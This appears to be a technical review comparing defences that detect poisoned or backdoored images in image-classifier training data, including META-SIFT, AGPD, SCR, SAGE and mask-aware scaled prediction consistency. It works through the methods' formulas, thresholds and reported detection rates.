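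Most of the gain in a test with BadNets at 5% poison came from this last stage, which uses altered copies of the images. The full method could select 5,170 images from CIFAR-10 without including a poisoned one. With one Sifter instead of five, the number dropped to 1,550. Without the alterations it dropped to 280, fewer than the 1,000 images needed for the main experiments. Selecting by the older scores yielded at most 150, with or without the same alterations, so the bi-level split also contributes to the gain.

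### What META-SIFT selected

In the main experiments, META-SIFT selected 1,000 images per test. Zeng and colleagues tried twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, eleven on a set of German traffic signs, nine on a set of celebrity faces, and nine on each of three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In all 59 combinations of attack and dataset, the selection contained no poisoned images.

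The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. For attacks with a single target class, the percentages refer to that class. The column for older scores gives the best of the five for each attack, though a defender could not have known in advance which one that would be.

| Attack | Poison in the main test | Poison selected by the best older score | Poison selected by META-SIFT | Poison selected by META-SIFT when half is poisoned |
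|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats relabelled as dogs | 17% | 7% | 0% | 18% |
| Random wrong labels | 20% | 4% | 0% | 12% |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | 10% | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Narcissus, a newer clean-label attack | 10% | 6% | 0% | 29% |
| BadNets | 33% | 24% | 0% | 27% |
| Blend | 33% | 6% | 0% | 23% |
| Input-aware trigger, different for each image | 33% | 16% | 0% | 32% |

META-SIFT selects 100 images from each of the ten classes. In the attacks with one target class, the other nine classes contain no poison, so only 100 of the 1,000 selected images could have been poisoned. This makes selecting 1,000 clean images easier than it sounds, but 100 images chosen at random from a class that is one-third poison would almost certainly include some poisoned ones.

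META-SIFT also selected only clean images at lower poison levels, down to 1% of the target class, and at 40%. At 50% it failed against every attack. Zeng and colleagues consider this case unrealistic because poisoning most of the data behind a large image model would mean altering 200 million image-text pairs. But for attacks with one target class, META-SIFT failed when half of that class was poisoned, not half of the dataset. In CIFAR-10, an attacker can reach this level by relabelling 5,000 images, 10% of the dataset, as Tamang's attack did. In a dataset with 200 classes of 500 images, relabelling 500 images is enough, about 0.5% of the data.

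The selected sets worked as reference data when the majority assumption held. I-BAU reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor in a traffic-sign model to 10.7% with images from META-SIFT and 12.6% with images known to be clean. With images drawn at random from the poisoned dataset, the ASR was 96.6%. The frequency detector found 88.5% of the BadNets-poisoned samples with META-SIFT's set, 89.3% with a clean set and 44.9% with a random set.

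Zeng and colleagues also tested META-SIFT against two attacks designed with knowledge of how it works, which disguise the poisoned images to evade it. META-SIFT selected no poisoned images in either case. The BadNets result is better evidence, because that attack kept an ASR of around 90% when disguised, while the ASR of Narcissus fell from 100% to less than 10%.

### Why this is not full identification

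META-SIFT ranks the samples, and the user decides how many to take from the top. A defender who needs 1,000 reference images can choose that number without knowing anything about the attack. But to find all the poison, the defender would have to take exactly as many samples as are clean, which requires knowing the poison fraction. Pal and colleagues therefore conclude that META-SIFT fails their second condition, that a method must work without a hand-set threshold.

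Knowing the number of clean samples would not be enough either, because a selection of that size is pure only if every clean sample ranks ahead of every poisoned one. Pal and colleagues tested META-SIFT on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, selecting increasing shares of the clean samples. Small selections were accurate, but purity declined at shares of 80% to 100%. Their bi-level method, which fits a mask over the pixels, remained stable in the same test.

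They acknowledge that META-SIFT was never meant to do this. In most of their experiments, they poison 10% of the dataset. If they did the same here, about half of the target class was poisoned, which may also have put META-SIFT at a disadvantage.

Zeng and colleagues consider it safe to select about 5% of a dataset across attacks and datasets, but say this is too little to train a good model. Whether more can be selected safely depends on the attack. On the traffic signs, META-SIFT separated BadNets poison almost perfectly, but it could safely select only about 10% of the data when the attacker had switched labels and about 5% against Narcissus.

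The bottom of the ranking is less reliable than the top. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) discarded the 1,000 lowest-ranked images from a dataset of 50,000 that contained 500 poisoned images. On average, this removed between 24 and 105 of the poisoned images, depending on the attack. Random deletion would have removed ten, so the ranking did better than chance, but at least 79% of the poisoned images stayed in the dataset. All the attacks were clean-label, the kind for which META-SIFT's safe selection is smallest.

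### What a few trusted samples add

The alternative is to obtain trusted samples from elsewhere and use them to search the whole dataset. Three recent detectors do this with 22 to several thousand trusted samples, and none requires the poison fraction to be known.

*Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses ten clean images per class. Its method, AGPD, trains a network on the suspect data and calculates a gradient for each image, which shows how the score of the image's label would change if the activations in one layer changed. A stickered stop sign and a real speed-limit sign have similar features in the network, but the images themselves are very different, and their gradients should point in different directions.

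In each class AGPD takes a clean image as the reference and finds the image whose gradient points furthest away from the reference's. If the class contains poison, its gradients should be spread widely between these two. AGPD measures the spread and flags a class if it is extreme compared with the other classes, more than $e^2\approx 7.4$ on a robust version of the standard score. Within a flagged class, each image gets the closeness score

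$$s_i=\frac{1-\cos(g_i,g_{\text{far}})}{\big(1-\cos(g_i,g_{\text{far}})\big)+\big(1-\cos(g_i,g_{\text{ref}})\big)},$$

where $g_i$, $g_{\text{far}}$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ are the gradients of the image, the furthest image and the reference. A score of 1 means that the image points the same way as the reference, and 0 that it points the same way as the furthest image. AGPD removes images that score below 0.05, finds the new furthest image and repeats. It goes on until the class is empty, then looks back for the round at which the distribution of scores had settled and keeps only the removals up to that point.

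Yuan and colleagues chose both thresholds once and used them for all attacks. With most attacks at 10% poison, AGPD had an average TPR of 96.7% and an FPR of 0.2% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, the rates were 99.9% and 0.1%. With one clean image per class, AGPD still had a TPR above 90% against many of the attacks, but it raised more false alarms.

AGPD did much worse when others tested it on attacks that used less poison. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, compared it with their own detector in 30 settings, mostly with 1% or 5% poison, and gave AGPD 30 clean images per class. In ten of the settings, AGPD found none of the poison in any of ten runs but flagged some clean images each time, so it had probably picked the wrong class. Its average TPR was 71% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on CIFAR-100. The user never has to set AGPD's constants, but the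 ones that worked at 10% poison evidently do not work for every attack.

SCR, the detector that Yang and colleagues propose, uses its trusted samples in two ways. The first is to remove ordinary variation. SCR represents the features $h_i$ of each suspect image as closely as it can by a weighted average of the features of the clean images with the same label, and keeps the remainder:

$$r_i=h_i-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j^{\text{clean}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1.$$

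A clean image of an unusual bird may also leave a large remainder, so size alone is weak evidence of poisoning. Poisoned images should have remainders that point in a similar direction, because they share a trigger. SCR estimates a common shift for each class and flags a class if its shift stands out from those of the other classes. It then scores each image in the flagged class by how far its remainder extends along that shift. When Yang and colleagues used the size of the remainder instead of its direction, the TPR on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 70.2%.

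The second use of the trusted samples is to set the threshold. SCR calculates the same score for each clean reference image, leaving that image out of its own average. If the $m$ reference scores in a class have mean $\bar s$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, it flags suspect images above

$$\bar s+t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+1/m},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and should let 1% of clean images through as false alarms. With 30 references, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

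SCR's average TPR was at least 99.7% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with FPRs of 2.0%, 0.4% and 0.2%. On the unpoisoned datasets it flagged no class and removed no samples, unlike spectral signatures and SPECTRE, which always remove some.

The threshold is not as well calibrated as the formula implies. An FPR of 2% on CIFAR-10 is nearly 1,000 clean images. If SCR flagged only the attacked class, as intended, it discarded about a fifth of the clean images there instead of 1%. This may be because SCR fits the direction of the shift to the suspect images, which then score higher along it than the reference images do. Yang and colleagues give this explanation for why the FPR rose to between 47% and 63% when they skipped the class screening and applied the threshold to every class. The low overall FPR is therefore mostly due to the screening, which assumes that the attacker has one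 target class, since a class can only stand out if most of the others are clean.

SAGE needs far fewer trusted images, but some of them have to be poisoned. For CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues use two verified clean images from each class and two confirmed poisoned ones, 22 in total. They train a network on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together, so the network never sees the suspect data. Each suspect image then gets an estimated probability of being poisoned,

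$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}},$$

where $j$ runs over the 22 verified images, $g_j$ is 1 for the poisoned ones and 0 for the clean ones, sim is the cosine similarity of the features and $\tau$ is a scale learned in training. SAGE removes images with a probability of at least 0.5.

The strictness of that 50% cutoff depends on the mix of verified images. An image equally similar to all 22 gets a 9% probability of being poisoned, and to reach 50% the two poisoned references must together outweigh the 20 clean ones. The number of false alarms also depends on how the clean images are chosen. Two from every class led to about 200, while the same number drawn without regard to class led to between 1,500 and 2,200.

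Han and colleagues tested SAGE mainly on triggerless attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total, and at most 5% of the attacks still succeeded. It was less effective against backdoors, cutting the ASR of Narcissus from 91% to 13% but leaving three other clean-label backdoors with ASRs of 27%, 34% and 46%. In a triggerless test on Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images.

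A defender with two confirmed poisoned images already knows that an attack took place, which may be realistic after an incident but not during a routine check. The method also relies on the other poisoned images resembling those two. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one of the "clean" images is poisoned, and the inspectors' record on clean-label attacks suggests this could easily happen.

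Trusted samples can also be hard to collect when a dataset has many classes. Thirty per class is 300 images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, or 6% of the dataset. SCR's detection deteriorated with only three to five per class. META-SIFT could supply some of these samples, since 6% is close to the share it can select safely, but only if most of each class is clean.

Many of the attacks on Tiny ImageNet violate that condition. At 1% poison, an attacker who relabels images from other classes adds 1,000 images to a class that has 500 of its own, so two-thirds of the class is poison. A method that relies on the majority would mistake the poisoned group for the clean one. SCR found all of the BadNets poison in this setting with an FPR of 0.06%, because it used 30 trusted images to identify the clean group.

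## Mask-aware scaled prediction consistency: how the bi-level split works

Pal and colleagues' method relies on how a backdoored network classifies images brightened far beyond their normal range. If the network has learned that a sticker means "speed limit", it should keep predicting "speed limit" even when the rest of the image has turned almost white. A network that recognises a stop sign by its shape and lettering should change its prediction once those have disappeared. The method needs no trusted samples and, unlike META-SIFT, does not assume that most of each class is clean.

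### Multiplying the pixels

The idea comes from a detector for models already in use. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, consider a defender who can only send images to someone else's model and see the predicted class, and who wants to block inputs with a trigger as they arrive. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). SCALE-UP multiplies all of an image's pixels by a whole number $n$, cuts every value above 1 back to 1, and checks whether the predicted class is still the same. It does this for each number in a set of scales $\mathcal S$. The share of agreements is the image's scaled prediction consistency (SPC):

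$$\text{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal S}\mathbb 1\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\}.$$

Here $C(x)$ is the predicted class, and $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if not. SCALE-UP treats an image as triggered if its SPC is above a threshold the defender has to choose. Guo and colleagues give 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 as an example set of scales, while Pal and colleagues use every whole number from 2 to 12.

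To test the idea, Guo and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without a backdoor and tracked their confidence in their original predictions as the images got brighter. In the network without a backdoor, confidence fell for both clean and triggered images. In the backdoored network, it fell for clean images but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. The trigger's appearance alone did not produce this stability, so it depends on what the network has learned about the trigger. The results were the same for ISSBA, an attack that hides a different, invisible pattern in each image.

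Brightening also works better than other ways of disturbing an image. SCALE-UP averaged an AUROC of 0.93 across six attacks on CIFAR-10. When Guo and colleagues added random noise of increasing strength instead, the average fell to 0.72, and detection of WaNet and ISSBA was no better than chance.

SCALE-UP also offers a proof for a simplified model that classifies an image by a weighted vote of all the training images, giving more weight to similar ones. A triggered image is closer to the poisoned training images than to the clean ones because they share the trigger. If there are as many poisoned images as clean ones, the poisoned ones hold at least half the weight, and the model predicts the target class at every scale. The proof does not closely match a real attack, because it requires half the data to be poisoned, compared with 5% to 10% in most of the experiments, and it multiplies the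 pixel values without capping them at 1. The experiments are better evidence. With only 0.4% of the data poisoned and an ASR below 70%, SCALE-UP still had an AUROC above 0.95 on the triggered images that fooled the network, and above 0.8 on all triggered images.

Guo and colleagues list two weaknesses of SCALE-UP. Detection may get much worse if the network has learned the backdoor only weakly. It may also fail on simple datasets such as handwritten digits or German traffic signs, where they suspect that networks fit the clean images so closely that scaling doesn't change those predictions either. An attacker who controlled the training could also evade SCALE-UP, cutting its AUROC to 0.467, but adding a little random noise then largely disabled the backdoor.

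The second weakness could matter more for a defender splitting a training set. SCALE-UP examines new images, but this defender's network has already trained on every clean image being checked. When Pal and colleagues applied SPC to training sets, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.83 for BadNets and 0.73 for WaNet, compared with 0.97 and 0.92 in Guo and colleagues' tests. The triggers and networks also differed, so the gap may have other causes.

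### Triggers that vanish and clean images that survive

Most of the failures come from clipping pixel values at 1. At scale $n$, every pixel with a value of $1/n$ or more becomes 1. Doubling the pixel values turns the brighter half of the range into 1, and at a scale of 12 only pixels below about 0.083 stay under 1. Pixels that are completely black or already at 1 never change. A patch of black and white squares therefore looks the same at every scale, while the shading on a bird's wing disappears after a few steps.

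But the patch also has to stand out from its background. In one of Pal and colleagues' ImageNet examples, the network assigned an image with a BadNets patch to the target class before scaling, but to a different class at scales of 5, 7, 9 and 11. Scaling had made the image around the patch so bright that the trigger blended in.

The Blend attack poses a more basic problem because scaling can erase its trigger. Pal and colleagues mix 80% of the original image with 20% of the trigger pattern, so a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 becomes a value between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the pattern. At a scale of 3, all of these values become 1 and the pattern disappears. It lasts longer only in the dark parts of the image. In one CIFAR-10 image, the trigger had practically vanished at a scale of 7. On CIFAR-10, SPC separated Blend's poisoned images from clean ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50.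 Guo and colleagues did not include Blend among the six attacks in their main tests.

Pal and colleagues found three ways that clean images can also keep their predictions. The most common involves dark objects. A pixel value of 0.05 only reaches 0.6 when multiplied by 12, so a dark object keeps its structure and may even become easier to see.

Less often, scaling turns an image completely white without changing the prediction, as with one aeroplane image that the network still classified as an aeroplane.

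The third case is an image of a cat whose features vanished at high scales, leaving only a yellow patch. The network still classified the image as a cat at a scale of 9. To test whether the patch was responsible, Pal and colleagues pasted it onto a black image and one with faint noise, and the network classified both as cats. When they pasted it onto another photograph, the prediction did not change to "cat". The network had apparently learned a weak link between the patch and the class, which a detector that looks for stable predictions can't easily distinguish from a planted backdoor.

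One remedy is to scale the network instead of the pixels. *IBD-PSC* (2024) describes a detector that multiplies the parameters of some of the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers. Unlike pixel brightness, these parameters have no upper limit, so the scaled values don't have to be cut off. Against three attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was close to 1 once the multiplier reached 1.5. Pal and colleagues still scale pixels, but try to scale only those in the trigger.

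### The mask, the shift and the vote

If the defender knew which pixels the trigger occupies, they could black out all the others before scaling. This would remove the dark objects and yellow patches that make clean images look suspicious, as well as the bright background that a trigger patch can disappear into.

Pal and colleagues do this with a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel position and is the same for every image. They also subtract a small constant $\tau=0.1$ from every pixel first. The altered image is

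$$x_i^m=(x_i-\tau)\odot m,$$

where $\odot$ means that each pixel is multiplied by its own mask value. The mask-aware SPC (MSPC) loss is then

$$\ell_{\text{MSPC}}(x_i,m)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal S}\phi_n,\qquad \phi_n=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if } C(n\cdot x_i^m)=C(x_i)\\-1&\text{if not.}\end{cases}$$

Each scale contributes +1 if the masked and brightened image gets the same prediction as the untouched original, and −1 otherwise. Pal and colleagues call the combined value a loss, but it works as a suspicion score that should be high for poisoned images.

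The shift is meant to keep the trigger visible at higher scales. With the shift and a mask value of 1, a pixel reaches full brightness at scale $n$ only if it started at $\tau+1/n$ or more. At a scale of 12, the shift raises this minimum from 0.083 to 0.183.

Mask values between 0 and 1 have a similar but stronger effect. The brightest possible pixel has a value of 0.9 after the shift, so a mask value below about 0.09 keeps it under 1 even at a scale of 12. A low mask value can preserve the faint shading of a Blend pattern that scaling would otherwise wipe out. The fitted masks may well work this way, since Pal and colleagues had to set the cutoff for a visible pixel as low as 0.08 in some cases and 0.001 in others to show the masks in figures.

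The difference can be large for individual images. Pal and colleagues show six poisoned images, one for each of six attacks, that plain SPC would miss. Five of them kept their prediction at two of the 11 scales, and the sixth at only one. With the mask and the shift, all six kept it at every scale. Six clean images kept their prediction at nine or more scales without the mask and at none with it. These are hand-picked successes, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it works.

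The mask builds on Cognitive Distillation, a 2023 detector that looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the network's prediction. This part tends to be smaller in poisoned images than in clean ones, because the trigger alone is enough to preserve the prediction. Cognitive Distillation fits a mask to each image separately and needs clean data to decide how small a part is suspicious. Pal and colleagues instead fit a single mask to all the suspected images together.

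### The hierarchical splitting problem

The defender starts with neither a mask that locates the trigger nor a set of known poisoned images. Either one would be enough to find the other, so Pal and colleagues look for both at once.

Let $\hat w_i$ be the defender's guess for image $i$, with 1 for poisoned and 0 for clean. The outer level chooses the guesses:

$$\min_{\hat w\in\{0,1\}^N}\ \sum_{i=1}^N(1-\hat w_i)\,\ell_{\text{MSPC}}\big(x_i,m^*(\hat w)\big).$$

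The factor $1-\hat w_i$ is zero for suspected images, so the sum runs only over those treated as clean. The sum is lowest when the clean part contains every image with a negative score and none with a positive score.

The inner level finds the best mask for the images currently under suspicion:

$$m^*(\hat w)=\arg\min_m\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\hat w_i\,\frac1{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal S}D_{\text{KL}}\big(F(x_i)\,\|\,F(n\cdot x_i^m)\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1.$$

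$F(x)$ is the network's probabilities for all the classes, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term is small when the masked and brightened images get nearly the same probabilities as the originals. The second term is the sum of the mask values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so it penalises large masks. Together they favour the smallest set of pixels that preserves the network's predictions on the suspected images. If those images share a trigger, that set should be the trigger, or the part of it that the network relies on.

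META-SIFT has the same two-level structure, but its inner variable is all of a classifier's weights. ResNet-18, which Pal and colleagues mainly use, has around 11 million weights. A mask for a CIFAR-10 image has at most 3,072 values, and the network's weights stay fixed while the mask changes.

META-SIFT also needs a model that has not learned the backdoor, whereas Pal and colleagues train one network on the whole dataset and rely on it to learn the backdoor well. They leave out the usual data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the training images) because it can weaken a backdoor. A defender can do without it because nobody has to deploy the network.

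This difference also affects how each method decides which part is clean. META-SIFT needs a clean majority to tell the correct split from one with the clean and poisoned parts swapped. The bi-level method identifies the poisoned part as the one whose predictions stay consistent under scaling, and its two formulas don't require that part to be the smaller one. However, Pal and colleagues assume a small poison fraction throughout and test nothing above 10% of the dataset, so this advantage is theoretical.

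Because all images share one mask, the method adds the assumption that the trigger affects roughly the same pixel positions in each of them. This holds for a patch in a fixed corner, and for a Blend pattern or a WaNet distortion that covers every image in the same way. A sticker whose position varies between images would need a mask covering everywhere it might appear, and that mask would also let through more of the clean images. ISSBA's patterns, which differ from image to image, may be harder still. Plain SPC detected ISSBA well in Guo and colleagues' tests, but Pal and colleagues do not include ISSBA in theirs.

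### Three approximations

Fitting a new mask for every possible split is infeasible, so Pal and colleagues change the inner level's loss, simplify the outer level, and alternate between the two levels.

The first change is why the inner level uses KL divergence instead of the vote. Gradient descent adjusts the mask by checking how a tiny change in each value affects the loss. But a tiny change almost never flips a vote, for example when there are two classes and the network assigns an image to the target class with a probability of 90%.

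| Probability of the target class after masking and scaling | Vote | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +1 | 0 |
| 60% | +1 | 0.23 |
| 40% | −1 | 0.55 |
| 10% | −1 | 1.76 |

The vote changes only when the probability passes 50%, so its gradient is zero everywhere else. KL divergence changes continuously with the probability, so its gradient gives a direction for moving the mask even when no vote is close to flipping. Reducing the divergence usually gains votes, but the inner level will also raise an image's probability from 60% to 90%, which makes no difference to the outer level.

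For the second simplification, Pal and colleagues hold the mask fixed in the outer level while they choose the guesses. This ignores the fact that changing the guesses would change the best mask, and therefore every image's score. The outer level can then be solved without optimisation by putting every image with a positive score in the suspected part and every image with a negative score in the clean part.

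With that in place, the whole procedure is short:

1. Train a network on the entire suspect dataset.
2. Start with a mask in which every value is 1.
3. Calculate each image's MSPC score with the current mask and suspect those above zero.
4. Fit the mask to the suspected images by gradient descent, using ten passes through the data for CIFAR-10 and five for the larger datasets.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for four rounds in total, and use the final scores to split the dataset.

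The stop-sign photographs illustrate what should happen, this time with made-up counts of agreements out of 11. One of the two stickered signs is on a dark street and the other is in front of a pale sky. One of the four clean signs was photographed at dusk.

| Photograph | Agreements with the starting mask | Score | Agreements with the fitted mask | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker, dark street | 8 | 0.45 | 11 | 1.00 |
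| Sticker, pale sky | 4 | −0.27 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Clean, dusk | 9 | 0.64 | 2 | −0.64 |
| Clean, daylight (three photographs) | 2 each | −0.64 | 1 each | −0.82 |

The first split wrongly flags the sign at dusk and misses the image with the sticker in front of the sky. The inner level then looks for a mask that preserves the predictions for the two flagged images. A few pixels are enough for the image with a sticker, but the sign at dusk would need most of the picture, which the size penalty discourages. If the penalty is strong enough, the mask shrinks to the sticker. The next outer step then flags the second image with a sticker and no longer flags the sign at dusk.

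The example also shows why the choice of $\lambda$ matters. Without a penalty, the mask could dim the whole image just enough to offset much of the scaling, and many clean images would keep their predictions too. If the penalty is too strong, the mask shrinks to zero and every image turns black. The network then gives all of them the same class, so only the images it had already put in that class keep their original prediction.

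The alternating rounds are not guaranteed to reach the right answer. A mask fitted to the wrong suspects could keep selecting them in later rounds. Pal and colleagues call the scheme a compromise and justify it by its results.

The reported figures for the Blend attack suggest that the method can recover from a bad start. With a threshold of 0.5 and 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, plain SPC flagged 12.7% of the poisoned images and 18.3% of the clean ones. That is about 635 poisoned images among nearly 8,900 suspects, so only 7% of the suspected part would have been poisoned, compared with 10% of the whole dataset. The full method still ended up flagging nearly all the Blend poison, although its first round also includes the shift, which may give it a better start than plain SPC.

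The shared mask is a likely reason. No small group of pixels would preserve the predictions for all of the thousands of wrongly suspected clean images, because their objects differ in shape and position. The few hundred poisoned images share the trigger, so fitting the mask to it lowers the loss on all of them at once and requires only a small mask.

### Zero as a majority vote

The split in the last step uses a threshold of zero, which Pal and colleagues present as built into the method. It is easy to work out what this threshold means. If an image keeps its prediction at $a$ of the 11 scales, it gets $a$ votes of +1 and $11-a$ votes of −1, so its score is

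$$\ell_{\text{MSPC}}=\frac{a-(11-a)}{11}=\frac{2a-11}{11}.$$

The score is −0.09 with five agreements and +0.09 with six. It is positive exactly when $a$ is at least 6, so the method flags an image if most of the scales agree. Pal and colleagues chose an odd number of scales to prevent ties.

Plain SPC is $a/11$, so for the same agreements the MSPC score is $2\cdot\text{SPC}-1$, and an MSPC threshold of zero is equivalent to an SPC threshold of 0.5. Replacing 0 and 1 with −1 and +1 moves the halfway point to zero but doesn't change any decision. Any improvement over plain SPC with a threshold of 0.5 therefore has to come from the learned mask and the accompanying shift. The threshold works only if these give poisoned images well over half the votes and clean images well under half.

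The choice of scales also affects what a majority means, so it partly sets the threshold even though the user never picks a cutoff. Suppose that once an image's prediction changes, it doesn't change back as the image gets brighter. With scales from 2 to 12, a majority is 6 of 11, so the prediction must stay the same up to a scale of 7. With scales from 2 to 22, a majority is 11 of 21, so it must stay the same up to 12. A user who added several scales just above 1, which hardly alter an image, would flag almost everything.

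The trigger in the Blend image had practically vanished at a scale of 7. If the prediction also changed at that scale, the image had five agreements without the mask, one short of a majority.

The method may also flag a clean image for a reason unrelated to triggers. When Pal and colleagues applied a fitted mask to the cat with the yellow patch, the network assigned it to class 1, the attacker's target, at all four scales shown. The original prediction was "cat", so the method correctly clears the image. But if the network puts most masked clean images in class 1, the predictions for clean images that really belong to class 1 will match their original predictions at every scale, and the method will flag them. Flagging every clean image in one class would affect about 10% of the clean images in a dataset with ten equally large classes, and about 0.5% in one with 200.

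Counting votes also ignores how confident each prediction is. SCALE-UP has to count votes because its defender sees only the predicted class, but a defender who trained the network also has the probabilities. *IBD-PSC*, which scales the network's parameters, compares the two approaches and reports that using confidence instead of labels reduced false alarms on CIFAR-10, both in the target class and in the others. Pal and colleagues already use the probabilities to fit the mask and could have scored the images with them too, but that score would have no natural halfway point, so someone would have to choose a threshold.

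A built-in threshold can also stop working when the data changes. In one set of results in *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in datasets with classes of unequal size, MSPC found less than a third of the poisoned samples for every attack.

### The remaining settings

The user doesn't choose a threshold but must still choose several settings. Pal and colleagues' published code takes the scales, the number of rounds, the number of passes through the data per round and the batch size as options. The method also needs values for the shift and the size penalty. The network must be trained well enough to have learned any backdoor in the data.

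| Setting | Value used | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Scales | whole numbers from 2 to 12 | how bright the images get and what counts as a majority |
| Shift $\tau$ | 0.1 | how soon pixels reach full brightness |
| Size penalty $\lambda$ | not given with the other training details | how much of the image the mask keeps |
| Rounds | 4 | how often the suspects and the mask are updated |
| Passes per round | 10 for CIFAR-10, 5 for the larger datasets | how closely the mask fits the current suspects |

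None of these settings requires the user to know the poison fraction, which is an advantage over the 1.5 rule. A slightly wrong shift may do no harm. Pal and colleagues varied the shift from 0.05 to 0.15 across six attacks on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC stayed above 0.9 in most cases. They report no such test for the size penalty or the number of rounds. The penalty is more worrying because it determines whether the mask ends up on the trigger or on something else.

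A defender also can't tune these settings on the suspect dataset, because that would require knowing which samples are poisoned. The practical option is to plant a test backdoor in similar data and adjust the settings until the method finds it. This needs no trusted samples, since the defender knows which images they altered, but it tunes the method to a trigger the defender chose.

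## Mask-aware scaled prediction consistency: what a threshold of zero finds and misses

Pal and colleagues tested their method, MSPC, in 2024 on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For each test they trained a ResNet-18 on the poisoned dataset three times and averaged the results. The poison fraction was 10% in the main tests, except for one attack that used 0.3%. At the built-in threshold of zero, which amounts to a majority vote of the scales, MSPC found nearly all the poisoned images in most tests. On CIFAR-10 it also flagged about as many clean images as poisoned ones, and it is not clear that MSPC can tell the two apart within the attacker's target class.

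### How well the score ranks the images

The AUROC comparison, which does not depend on the threshold, includes plain SPC and three other scores. ABL flags images whose loss falls unusually fast early in training. SD-FCT compares the network's features for an image before and after rotating or distorting it. STRIP blends each image with clean ones and flags it if the network's prediction stays confident. STRIP had the advantage of 100 clean images, while MSPC used none. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10.

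| Attack | MSPC | Plain SPC | ABL | SD-FCT | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.951 | 0.832 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blend | 0.953 | 0.503 | 0.934 | 0.956 | 0.996 |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | 0.954 | 0.925 | 0.697 | 0.542 | 0.989 |
| TUAP, another clean-label attack | 0.928 | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.692 | 0.986 |
| Trojan, a patch derived from a network's weights | 0.955 | 0.769 | 0.907 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
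| WaNet, simplified | 0.933 | 0.726 | 0.844 | 0.412 | 0.896 |
| DFST, a change of style | 0.575 | 0.352 | 0.848 | 0.886 | 0.768 |
| Adaptive blend, 0.3% poison | 0.905 | 0.331 | 0.452 | 0.423 | 0.138 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.656 | 0.794 | 0.721 | 0.846 |

MSPC has the highest average, but STRIP beats it on six of the eight attacks. MSPC's lead depends on the adaptive blend attack, which Qi and colleagues built to defeat latent separability. Without that row, STRIP averages 0.947 and MSPC 0.893. STRIP scores 0.138 on that attack, far worse than guessing, because it ranks most of the poisoned images as less suspicious than the clean ones. MSPC is the only one of the five methods that does better than chance on this attack.

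Some of STRIP's good results have not held up either. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues found that it caught only 1.2% of the WaNet-poisoned images on CIFAR-10 while flagging 9.1% of the clean ones. They may have used a different version of WaNet from the simplified one that Pal and colleagues used.

MSPC did badly on DFST, an attack that makes the whole image look as if it was taken at sunrise. Pal and colleagues call this a potential limitation and recommend more work on such attacks. The cause may be that MSPC shares one mask across images, while the sunrise effect changes each image according to its content.

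On the larger datasets, MSPC's AUROC was between 0.984 and 0.998. On the ImageNet subset, it had the highest average, but STRIP did slightly better on Blend, with 0.992 against 0.984. Pal and colleagues' statement that MSPC outperformed all the baselines there is therefore true of the average but not of every attack. The results do not seem to depend on ResNet-18, at least for BadNets, since MSPC's AUROC with a small vision transformer was 0.980 or higher on all three datasets.

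### From rates to counts

A defender who uses MSPC as intended gets a list of flagged images. The table converts the rates reported at the zero threshold into numbers of images, for datasets of 50,000 images (CIFAR-10) and 100,000 images (Tiny ImageNet).

| Test | TPR | FPR | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100% | 15.6% | 5,000 | 7,020 | 42% |
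| CIFAR-10, Blend | 99.9% | 10.4% | 4,995 | 4,680 | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 100% | 10.2% | 5,000 | 4,590 | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 87.9% | 11.3% | 4,395 | 5,085 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, 5% poison | 100% | 16.6% | 2,500 | 7,885 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive blend, 0.3% poison | 90.4% | 12.0% | 136 | 5,982 | 2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 100% | 0.6% | 10,000 | 540 | 95% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Blend | 97.9% | 0.6% | 9,790 | 540 | 95% |

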